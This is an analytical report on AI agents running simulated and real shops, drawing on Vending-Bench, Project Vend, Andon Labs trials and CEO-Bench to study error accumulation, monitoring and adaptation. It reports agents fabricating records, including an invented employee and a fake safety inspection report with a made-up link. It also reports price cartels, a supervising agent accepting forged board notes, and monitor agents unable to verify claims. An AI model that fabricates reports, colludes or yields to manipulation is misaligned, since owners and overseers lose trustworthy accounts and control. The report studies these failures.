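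Increasing model size fixed the first problem but not the second. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse when the history contained errors. This is likely because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of errors probably continues with another one. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar effect in code, where an existing error made a model 7 to 200 times more likely to produce another of the same type. But many of the errors in that study appeared where the existing code had none, so copying was only part of the problem.

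Newer models seem much less prone to self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues turned on "thinking" in the Qwen3 models, so that they wrote out their reasoning before answering, accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because developers train these models with rewards for correct answers, which weakens their tendency to continue a text in the most probable way. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models without thinking, deleting the history helped, but asking them to check their own work didn't completely solve the problem.

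*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) also reports that thinking removes the effect, but it cites this same experiment rather than repeating it. It cites separate work in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. Leading agents now generally reason before they act, so the simple form of self-conditioning is probably a smaller threat than it was in early 2025. However, adding up numbers is very different from running a shop, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real work.

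Errors would still accumulate even if self-conditioning disappeared. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model correctly adds the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that makes a mistake on turn 5 can therefore get every later turn right and still have the wrong total on turn 100. If the lamp shop's stock record is 40 lamps too high, the agent can subtract each sale correctly for months and still sell lamps it doesn't have. Keeping a correct record may also be easier to disrupt than carrying out each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, inserting blocks of extra text harmed the model's ability to keep a counter updated at every step much more than its ability to do the step itself.

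### Vending-Bench in February 2025

In the first well-known test of an agent running a business over a long period, the worst failures usually began with one false belief about a delivery. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent did the physical jobs on request. The models are now old, but the study describes their failures in more detail than most later studies do.

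A formula simulated the customers, with demand depending on price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of goods. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. The agent could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had three kinds of storage for notes. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold goods at wholesale price.

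Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task spent five hours on it, using the same tools through a chat window.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
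| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

On average, the best model earned far more than the person, but no model's worst run came close to the person's result. Comparing worst runs favors the person, who did only one. Backlund and Petersson argue that people's results would vary less than models' results, but their evidence is mainly that the person thought bankruptcy was very unlikely.

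The worst runs are also hard to compare because the limit was on messages instead of days. An agent that has stopped trading still pays a $2 daily fee, so it finishes with more money if its messages cover fewer days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $476 is the starting money minus 12 of these fees.

In its best run, the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock and average daily sales of each product, and worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misremembered the rules and thought ten days without sales would end the business. It wrote to a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.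 It answered each later reminder to continue by saying there was no business left to run.

Other models began with much the same mistake but failed in different ways. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in the wholesaler's email, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't carry out, and it took no action for about 1,300 messages.

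In each of these runs, errors accumulated from one uncorrected false belief rather than from small, unrelated slips. The agent took many steps that would have made some sense if the belief were true. In the repair formula, $r$ was close to zero for that fault, though not always exactly zero. For example, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then reread an old email, realized from its date that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them, and started selling again.

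Backlund and Petersson also asked whether agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. They compared the average day on which each model's sales stopped with the average day on which its window became full:

| | Sales stopped | Window full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 35 | Day 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 8 | Day 32 |
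| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 25 | Day 111 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between when the context window filled and when the agent broke down was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than agents with a smaller one. These results are evidence against the idea that agents break down just because their input keeps getting longer, since in several cases it had stopped growing weeks before. Forgetting could still be a cause, because an agent with a full window loses old text every day, and a breakdown on day 102 could come from something that left the window on day 90. Nine averages are also a small sample, and results varied widely between runs of the same model. The records of the runs provide stronger evidence, as the typical failure started when the agent misread a recent email.

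### Vending-Bench 2 and the rising average

The second version of the test runs for a full simulated year regardless of how many messages the agent uses. Other changes, according to Epoch AI, include suppliers that try to exploit the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. Assuming that an order has arrived is now a more serious mistake, because some orders never arrive. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold goods don't count. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

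Scores have roughly doubled since the test appeared. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported an average balance of about $5,480, the highest in its comparison. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to the version in which agents compete with each other, but Opus 5 finished that version with about $7,000.

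Newer models haven't always scored higher. In his conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and reported that the newer Opus 4.8 did much worse. Anthropic had said that it removed a part of training meant to develop business skills, which seemed to him to explain the drop, though nobody has isolated the cause. Andon Labs (2026) also reports, in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier models. A higher score can therefore reflect business training or a greater willingness to cheat, as well as steadier work.

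Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, and Opus 5's average is about 18% of that. Unlike the $844 human result in the original test, the $63,000 was not measured. Opus 5's shortfall also doesn't measure how far errors accumulate, because an agent could make no identifiable mistake all year and still earn much less by accepting the first price each wholesaler offered.

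A rising average is also weak evidence of reliability. Five runs that all end near $11,182 have the same average as four that end near $13,980 and one that ends with nothing. Of the two best models in the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average more than twice o3-mini's, but it increased its net worth in three runs out of five, while o3-mini did so in four. An investor with many vending machines might have preferred Sonnet, but someone with only one had some reason to choose o3-mini.

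Publishing the result of every run would help, but five runs are too few to measure how often rare disasters happen. An agent that ruins one business in five has a 33% chance of completing five runs without ruining any. To be 95% confident that an agent ruins fewer than one business in 20, a tester would need 59 runs without a ruined business. In Vending-Bench 2, those runs would use between 3.5 and 6 billion tokens.

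## Noticing that something has gone wrong

Monitoring, which limits how fast an agent can repair faults, sounds like a single act but takes five steps. Suppose the lamp shop normally gets about ten orders a day and its payment link stops working on some phones:

| Step | In the lamp shop | How an agent can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an expectation | About ten orders a day | The agent never worked out the average, or the figure has left its context window |
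| Look at the state | Count today's orders | Nothing calls the agent, or something calls it about another matter |
| See the gap | Four orders instead of ten | The agent reads "four orders" and ships them |
| Judge that it matters | Decide that this is more than a slow day | The agent blames the weather |
| Act | Make a test purchase on a phone, then repair the link | The agent makes a note to investigate and never returns to it |

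A shopkeeper notices a quiet afternoon without deciding to check for one. A language model does nothing between calls, and the harness often calls it when something arrives, such as a customer's message. A broken payment link sends no message and reduces orders, which leads to fewer calls, so the worse the fault is, the fewer chances the agent has to notice it. The harness can also call the agent at fixed times, but the agent still has to choose what to check.

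Judging whether something is wrong is hard even for an agent that checks every day. If a shop averages ten orders a day and orders arrive independently, it will get four or fewer on about 3% of days, or about 11 days a year, even when nothing is wrong. An agent must also complete all five steps to fix a fault. If it completes each step 80% of the time, independently, it will fix about 33% of faults ($0.8^5$).

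These misses lead to three kinds of failure, and each needs a different remedy. An agent may not look at all, like the agents that slept through much of the Bottleneck Labs trial, and an alarm or a daily routine can fix that. It may look at a false record, such as a stock list that shows 40 lamps when the shelf is empty. It then needs evidence from outside its own records, such as a photo of the shelf, because rereading the list won't reveal the error. Or it may see the problem and fail to act on it. Another alarm wouldn't help in that case, because the agent already knows about the problem.

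There is little data on how often agents notice a problem but don't act on it. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarizes a study of more than 1,600 records of agents working in teams, in which mismatches between reasoning and action made up 13.2% of failures. That category covers more than ignoring a known problem, and the study wasn't about running businesses.

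### Project Vend, phase one

The records of Anthropic and Andon Labs' office shop describe all three failures in detail. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

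The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. It also had an email tool for ordering goods and hiring Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the fridge. The tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

Andon Labs adapted the Vending-Bench software in about three days, expecting the agent to study sales and try new snacks. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, co-founder Axel Backlund recalls that Slack requests for odd items dominated instead. The agent handled some of these well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it announced a pre-order service after a customer suggested the idea. It also refused orders for sensitive items.

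The agent lost much of its money because it didn't check costs. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal objects too. The agent quoted prices without researching what the items cost, so it sold some cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It reordered products that ran low, but it raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

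For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. To an agent running a shop, a payment sent to the wrong account looks the same as one the customer hasn't made yet. The agent couldn't have found this mistake by rereading its instructions to customers.

In other cases, people pointed out a problem and the agent still didn't fix it. One customer told it that the Coke Zero it sold for $3.00 was free from the staff fridge next to the shop, but the agent kept the same price. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them said that they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Customers also talked it into giving away some goods, including a tungsten cube.

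On March 31, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. After a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

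The agent then realized that it was April 1. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The setup was somewhat deceptive, since the agent was using Slack when its instructions described email. Although the agent recovered, a false event remained in the notes it relied on for later decisions, and only people who knew about the real meetings could recognize the entry as false.

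AI Central's newsletter account, *AI Runs the Store*, reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. The steepest drop came from a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent then sold below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but thought better tools and stronger prompts could fix many of the failures. Anthropic also suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

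### Project Vend, phase two

The report on the second phase, also part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared that December. The company had moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, without training either model specially for shopkeeping. It had added a second machine in San Francisco and opened others in New York and London. Several new tools made it easier to notice problems:

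- The inventory system always showed what the agent had paid for an item, so it could see when a price was below cost.
- A customer-records system kept track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries.
- A web browser let the agent check suppliers' prices and delivery information.
- Reminders let it schedule its own checks.
- Payment links let it collect money before ordering goods.

Anthropic also made some checks compulsory. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Anthropic added two more agents: Seymour Cash, a chief executive that set targets and approved financial decisions, and Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise.

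Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare at the shop as the phase went on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's weekly chart shows sharp losses in April and May 2025 and consistent profits from October. After the chief executive arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items.

The weekly figures combine all locations and products, so they can hide losses at a single location or on a single product. According to The Decoder, stress balls had a profit margin of more than 40%, while shop-branded hats sold at a 50% loss. Anthropic isn't entirely sure why the hats were so cheap.

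Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and says that the research tools helped a lot. The checks tended to raise prices and lengthen waits, but they made the agent's promises more realistic. They also meant that the agent no longer had to decide to look, which is one of the steps at which monitoring can fail. Anthropic gives some credit to better prompts and to moving merchandise to a separate agent, which let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drinks. It gives the chief executive little credit and says that the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

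### Which changes made the difference

This account of the causes is informed judgement, since Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together. It also kept adjusting the system throughout, so the phases weren't clearly separated. To measure the effect of the compulsory checks, Anthropic would have needed to run the old model with the new checks and the new model without them, for similar customers.

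The customers' behavior changed too. They were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed tricking the agent, and in the second phase they began to tire of pressing it for deals. Discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people asked for them. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson of Andon Labs says the real shop did worse than the simulation mainly because human customers could talk to the agent. An ordinary shop would probably have fewer customers who tested the agent for fun, but some might have worse motives.

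The timing suggests that adding a chief executive was not enough to produce the steady profits, which did not start before October. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published in August, describes a shop, apparently Anthropic's, where a chief executive and two other agents had already worked together for months. Yet none of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by then.

The closest thing to a comparison of the two setups is in the Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). It describes a three-week newsroom trial of a version on Sonnet 3.7, followed by one on Sonnet 4.5 with a chief executive. The machine had no sensors, so the agent had only the information that a reporter logged and customers entered at the checkout. Nearly 70 journalists could talk to it on Slack.

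The older version set all prices to zero after a journalist cited an invented company rule. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The newer version refused price cuts at first, but then also made everything free. The journalists had a week's practice by then, which made its job harder. Even so, a setup similar to the one that made money at Anthropic gave in to customers determined to get free goods. The improvement at Anthropic therefore probably depended partly on how hard its customers were trying.

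People also prevented some of the worst mistakes from affecting the shop's finances. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper no way to pay suppliers directly, so it had to check with a person before making a purchase. The profits reflect how the agents performed with this help, and the shop might have done much worse without it.

### A supervisor on the same model

A supervising agent helps by catching mistakes that the shopkeeper misses. If the shopkeeper misses a fraction $m$ of bad deals, and the supervisor misses a fraction $c$ of those, a fraction $mc$ gets past both. Suppose each agent alone would miss 20% of bad deals. If their mistakes are independent, $c$ is 0.2 and 4% get through. If they tend to miss the same deals and $c$ is 0.9, 18% get through, only slightly fewer than the 20% the shopkeeper would miss alone.

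A high $c$ is likely when both agents run on the same model. If training has made the shopkeeper too eager to please, it has probably done the same to the supervisor. They are also likely to lack the same facts. And if the supervisor learns about a deal only from the shopkeeper, it may never see the evidence that something is wrong.

At Anthropic, the chief executive agent approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred. Some of these approvals were presumably right, such as a refund for goods that never arrived, so the rate doesn't measure $c$. But while discounts fell, the agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic says both gave up all the revenue from a sale, so the agents had partly replaced discounts with more expensive concessions.

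The chief executive also made mistakes with simple figures. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80.

When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. They were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because many people don't know the law either, and a supervisor on a different model might also have missed it.

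The newsroom trial is a clearer case because the shopkeeper did notice the problem. A journalist posted forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. The shopkeeper reported an apparent fraud attempt, and the chief executive told it not to accept the notes unless a board member confirmed them. But after the two agents discussed it, the chief executive accepted the forged decision. Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that a full context window might have made the shopkeeper more likely to lose track of its goals and rules.

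Backlund told Latent Space about a similar pattern at Anthropic. The chief executive would start out strict, the shopkeeper would explain why a customer deserved an exception, and after some discussion the two would agree. Petersson hypothesizes that both agents are still helpful assistants underneath, and that hours of conversation fill their context windows with each other's messages instead of outside information. On some nights the agents talked until morning, trading messages about "eternal transcendence".

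Petersson's hypothesis combines two causes that need different remedies. If the problem is the agents' shared training, the supervisor should run on a different model. If the problem is their conversations, the supervisor should check invoices and bank records without debating each exception with the shopkeeper. We can't tell from the shop's record which cause matters more, because its agents shared both a model and a chat channel.

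Later models seem to need less supervision of this kind. Backlund said that with a newer Sonnet model, the shopkeeper was less likely to quote prices that were too low, and the chief executive had taken over new projects while the shopkeeper handled daily requests. But the two could still fail to coordinate, as when the chief executive told the shopkeeper not to buy an item, but the shopkeeper had already started the checkout and read the message only after completing it.

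### Faults that people found

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The machines used six language models and had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 users. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

Staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not every tool call or piece of reasoning, so Andon Labs had other agents look for misconduct in real time. To save money, it showed these agents only short, overlapping stretches of messages, and in many cases they couldn't verify whether the shop agent was telling the truth. Andon Labs also had a reasoning model search longer stretches of history afterward, and the harness prompted each agent once a day to reflect on its goals and actions.

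Andon Labs gives several examples of faults that came to light, or did no harm, because a person was involved:

| What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|
| Offered everything for $1 during a "Happy Hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck | Asked whether the promotion made financial sense |
| Claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts | Questioned it about the program, which didn't exist |
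| Wrote to MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms | Blocked the email in review |
| Agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 to customers impersonating Andon Labs staff | Kept control of the final purchase, so no order went through |

In the Happy Hour case, the agent had also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone questioned the promotion, the agent worked out that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It could evidently do the calculation but hadn't done it until asked. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the orders. Its warning still described the credit sale as a "major cash injection", so it had missed the problem with that sale.

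Agents sometimes created the false records themselves. Petersson asked one for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no file, but still sent him a made-up link and a summary saying that the inspectors had found no fire hazards. An owner who relied on such reports would have no reason to look further.

Noticing a problem is of limited use if the agent can't fix it or reach someone who can. An agent acting as chief executive noticed that customers were waiting for refunds, but only Andon Labs' staff could issue them, and the staff didn't respond for some time. The agent filled its reasoning with capital letters and warnings of a "nuclear" payment crisis, and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks.

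These cases show that agents could overlook very large errors until a person asked a simple question. They don't show what share of faults people find, because Andon Labs picked them for a report on safety. Such a report is unlikely to include a wrong price that an agent quietly corrected, and it won't include a fault that nobody noticed.

Lichtenberg describes similar problems in 2026, when an Andon Labs agent took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. Overwhelmed by simultaneous requests, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but struggled with a hundred at once.

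At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the staff noticed some of the AI agent's mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the company's account that the agent ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The agent also tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling too quickly by ordering 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

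Andon Labs relies partly on people to find its agents' faults. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they are "monitoring every interaction" at their San Francisco shop. Such monitoring will be harder to sustain if agents come to deal mainly with one another, which Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers plausible. Backlund told Latent Space that even with a handful of businesses, he and his colleagues skim the logs, occasionally have models read them, and are probably missing some things.

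## Changing strategy when conditions change

An agent that checks the lamp shop every day can see that orders are falling and still not know what to do about it. Customers who stay away don't explain why, and the decision that put them off may be three months old. The agent has probably changed other things since then, and so have its competitors. Its sales records also go out of date as the market changes, so a price that worked in spring can be wrong by autumn.

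### A price rise that pays off for three months

Suppose an agent runs a small software company with 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Each subscriber has a minimum acceptable quality that depends on the price, and cancels at the next monthly bill if the product falls below it. The agent can't see these minimums. At $20, they range evenly from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale, and the product's quality is 60.

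In month 1 the agent raises the price to $24. People expect more when they pay more, so every minimum rises by 8 points, to a range of 48 to 58. Nobody leaves, and monthly revenue rises from $20,000 to $24,000.

In month 4 a competitor releases a better product, which raises every minimum by another 5 points. The range is now 53 to 63, and the 30% of subscribers with minimums above 60 cancel. The table shows what would have happened with and without each event:

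| | Before the competitor's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $20 | 1,000 subscribers, $20,000 a month | 1,000 subscribers, $20,000 a month |
| Price of $24 | 1,000 subscribers, $24,000 a month | 700 subscribers, $16,800 a month |

Neither the price rise nor the release would have lost any subscribers by itself. But the agent sees only one of the sequences of events in the table. Its records show three good months after the price rise and 300 cancellations right after the release, so it will probably blame the release. By the end of month 3, the price rise has brought in an extra $12,000. From then on it costs the company $3,200 a month, and by the end of month 7 the company has earned less than it would have at the old price.

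Going back to $20 at that point would cut revenue to $14,000 unless some of the subscribers who left returned, because the 700 who remain are all willing to pay $24. Improving the product by 3 points before the release would have kept everyone, but the sales figures gave no sign that this was necessary.

The agent could separate the causes with an experiment, charging half the subscribers $24 and the other half $20. For three months the higher price would look better, because both halves would stay. In month 4, 150 of the 500 people paying $24 would leave and nobody paying $20 would, which would show that the price was partly responsible. Each such experiment would take three months to give an answer, so the agent could complete only five in 500 days if it ran them one after another.

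Random variation also slows learning, because an agent that reacts quickly to a drop in sales will often be reacting to chance. Suppose the lamp shop's average falls from ten orders a day to seven. If orders arrive independently, the agent needs about five days of sales before the drop is twice as large as the typical error in its average. If the average falls only to nine, it needs about 40 days, and the market may have changed again by then.

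### The CEO-Bench simulation

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a much larger market with similar rules. The test came out of Princeton University in June 2026 and was revised in July. An agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

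The agent controls the company by writing Python programs. It has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, developing the product, adding server capacity and negotiating with business customers. It can also search 19 database tables, which include subscriptions, payments, support tickets and past settings. The agent can take any number of actions in a simulated week. When it moves to the next week, the harness clears its history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent edits.

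There are 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Every simulated customer has a budget and a minimum quality that rises with the price, as in the example. If $Q_t$ is the quality the customer experiences on day $t$ and $Q^{\text{req}}_t$ is the quality they require at the current price, their satisfaction $S_t$ is

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)(Q_t - Q^{\text{req}}_t).$$

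The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satisfaction changes. If $\lambda$ were 0.97, satisfaction would reflect only about half the effect of a sudden price rise after 23 days. Unhappy customers open more support tickets and damage the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers. The agent never sees satisfaction or required quality, so it has to infer them from cancellations, tickets and posts on a simulated social network.

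The market also changes during the run. Customers' tastes drift, and an economic cycle affects how much they will pay. The agent gets economic figures late, and only as averages for past periods. Competitors occasionally release better products, which raises the quality that customers require.

Some of these changes are responses to what the agent does. If it improves the product for everyone, competitors can copy part of the improvement, and customers come to expect more. Even a sound investment in general quality can therefore lose much of its advantage within a few months. Improvements for one customer group are harder to copy.

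### Sixteen models, three runs each

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each on the same random seed. They list final cash only for each model's best run. The days of the other bankruptcies below are calculated from the average survival times and their spread, so the paired figures are approximate.

| Model | Best run | Other two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | One survived, one bankrupt on day 385 |
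| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | Both bankrupt around day 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | One survived, one bankrupt on day 134 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | Both survived |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | Both survived |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | One survived, one bankrupt on day 243 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | One survived, one bankrupt on day 412 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | Bankrupt around days 150 and 210 |
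| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | Bankrupt around days 240 and 390 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | Both survived |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | One survived, one bankrupt on day 258 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | Bankrupt around days 270 and 435 |
| GLM 5.1 | Bankrupt on day 319 | Bankrupt around days 1 and 147 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Bankrupt on day 160 | Bankrupt around days 105 and 145 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bankrupt on day 150 | Bankrupt around days 125 and 135 |
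| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt on day 59 | Bankrupt around days 15 and 35 |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the starting $1 million, and all 16 models finished below the rule-based baseline's $15.76 million.

Ranking models by their best run favors erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second, but two of its three companies failed in just over six months, which would matter more to an owner with only one company to entrust to it. Survival alone doesn't mean a model did well either. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in every run but lost nearly two-thirds of its money even in its best one.

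Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent could earn at most about $2.2 billion. They assume that the company reaches and keeps all 26 groups, then cut the result by about half to allow for practical difficulties. Since nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes close to that amount, the $15.76 million is a more useful benchmark.

### How the strategies changed during the run

In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days as the agent paid for advertising, development and servers. If the agent had judged its strategy by the bank balance, it might have given up. In Vending-Bench 2, the same model's average balance rose fairly steadily once it had found good suppliers and products, so the model had less need to keep investing through a long loss.

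The Fable 5 agent kept a fairly small customer base, mostly from one group, into the final week. It targeted 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. On day 469 it was still projecting its cash at different cancellation rates.

Claude Opus 4.8 attracted more customers early on. By day 231 of its best run, it was losing them quickly and wrote a program to measure the loss. The program calculated cancellation rates by plan and by how long ago customers had joined, counting only those whose renewals had come up. Of these roughly 16,000 customers, about 13,700 had canceled, including all 10,613 newer customers on one plan. The agent used the rates to forecast the next week's revenue. Its customer count fell to zero around the middle of the simulation.

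Opus 4.8 had measured its problem in detail, but either it had no strategy for keeping customers or it had decided that keeping them wasn't worth the cost. Its notes suggest that some of the decline was deliberate, since it stopped pursuing growth, collected what it could from existing customers, and became more passive once it had built up some cash. That can make sense in a test that counts only final cash. But Fable 5 kept its customers and finished with more than five times as much money, so Opus 4.8 probably gave up on growth too early.

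GPT-5.6 Sol also had no customers by day 420 of its best run, yet it finished with $11.3 million. An agent could evidently score well while running down the company, though an owner who wanted a working business after day 500 would have been much less satisfied.

Claude Opus 4.7 became cautious far earlier. It repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but only about $33,000 at the end of the one run it completed.

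Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three much weaker models. The stronger two put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each group, made better four-week cash forecasts and used the word "if" more often in their notes. These are reasonable signs of learning and planning, but models from the top and bottom of a ranking are likely to differ in many ways, and counting "if" is a crude measure of planning.

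Experiments that change the market give better evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, removing the competitors made the task much easier, and weakening them generally helped, so a changing market accounts for some of the difficulty. However, in a 50-day version, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with, even though they knew the run would be short and could have spent less. Conditions have little time to change in 50 days, so the agents must also have had trouble coordinating a business in the short term.

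The harness also made a large difference. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less when they ran in the coding products Claude Code and Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is those products' instructions, which are meant for software engineering.

### A fixed program that beats the agents

The rule-based baseline used a simple strategy and earned about 25% more than Fable 5's best run. It offers plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It targets one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It spends another $200 a day on general development and adjusts support spending to the number of subscribers. Once a week it changes server capacity by at most one level, aiming to keep servers 80% full. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on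 development and advertising.

The program uses no information about competitors or the economy, and it doesn't look for other customer groups or negotiate with businesses. Without revenue, its fixed spending on development and advertising would reduce the company's cash from $1 million to the $100,000 limit in about 130 days. It keeps investing when an agent tracking its cash might well cut back.

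An agent could have beaten every model in the test by choosing this strategy on day 1 and leaving it alone, so slow adaptation may not fully explain why the agents failed. Some may have lost money by changing course too often, as the GutCheck agent did when it changed a price six times in 12 hours. Still, steady spending on one group's needs is a way to deal with competitors, because the product keeps improving as customers expect more. The program's designers had already chosen the right sort of response, so the program didn't have to find it.

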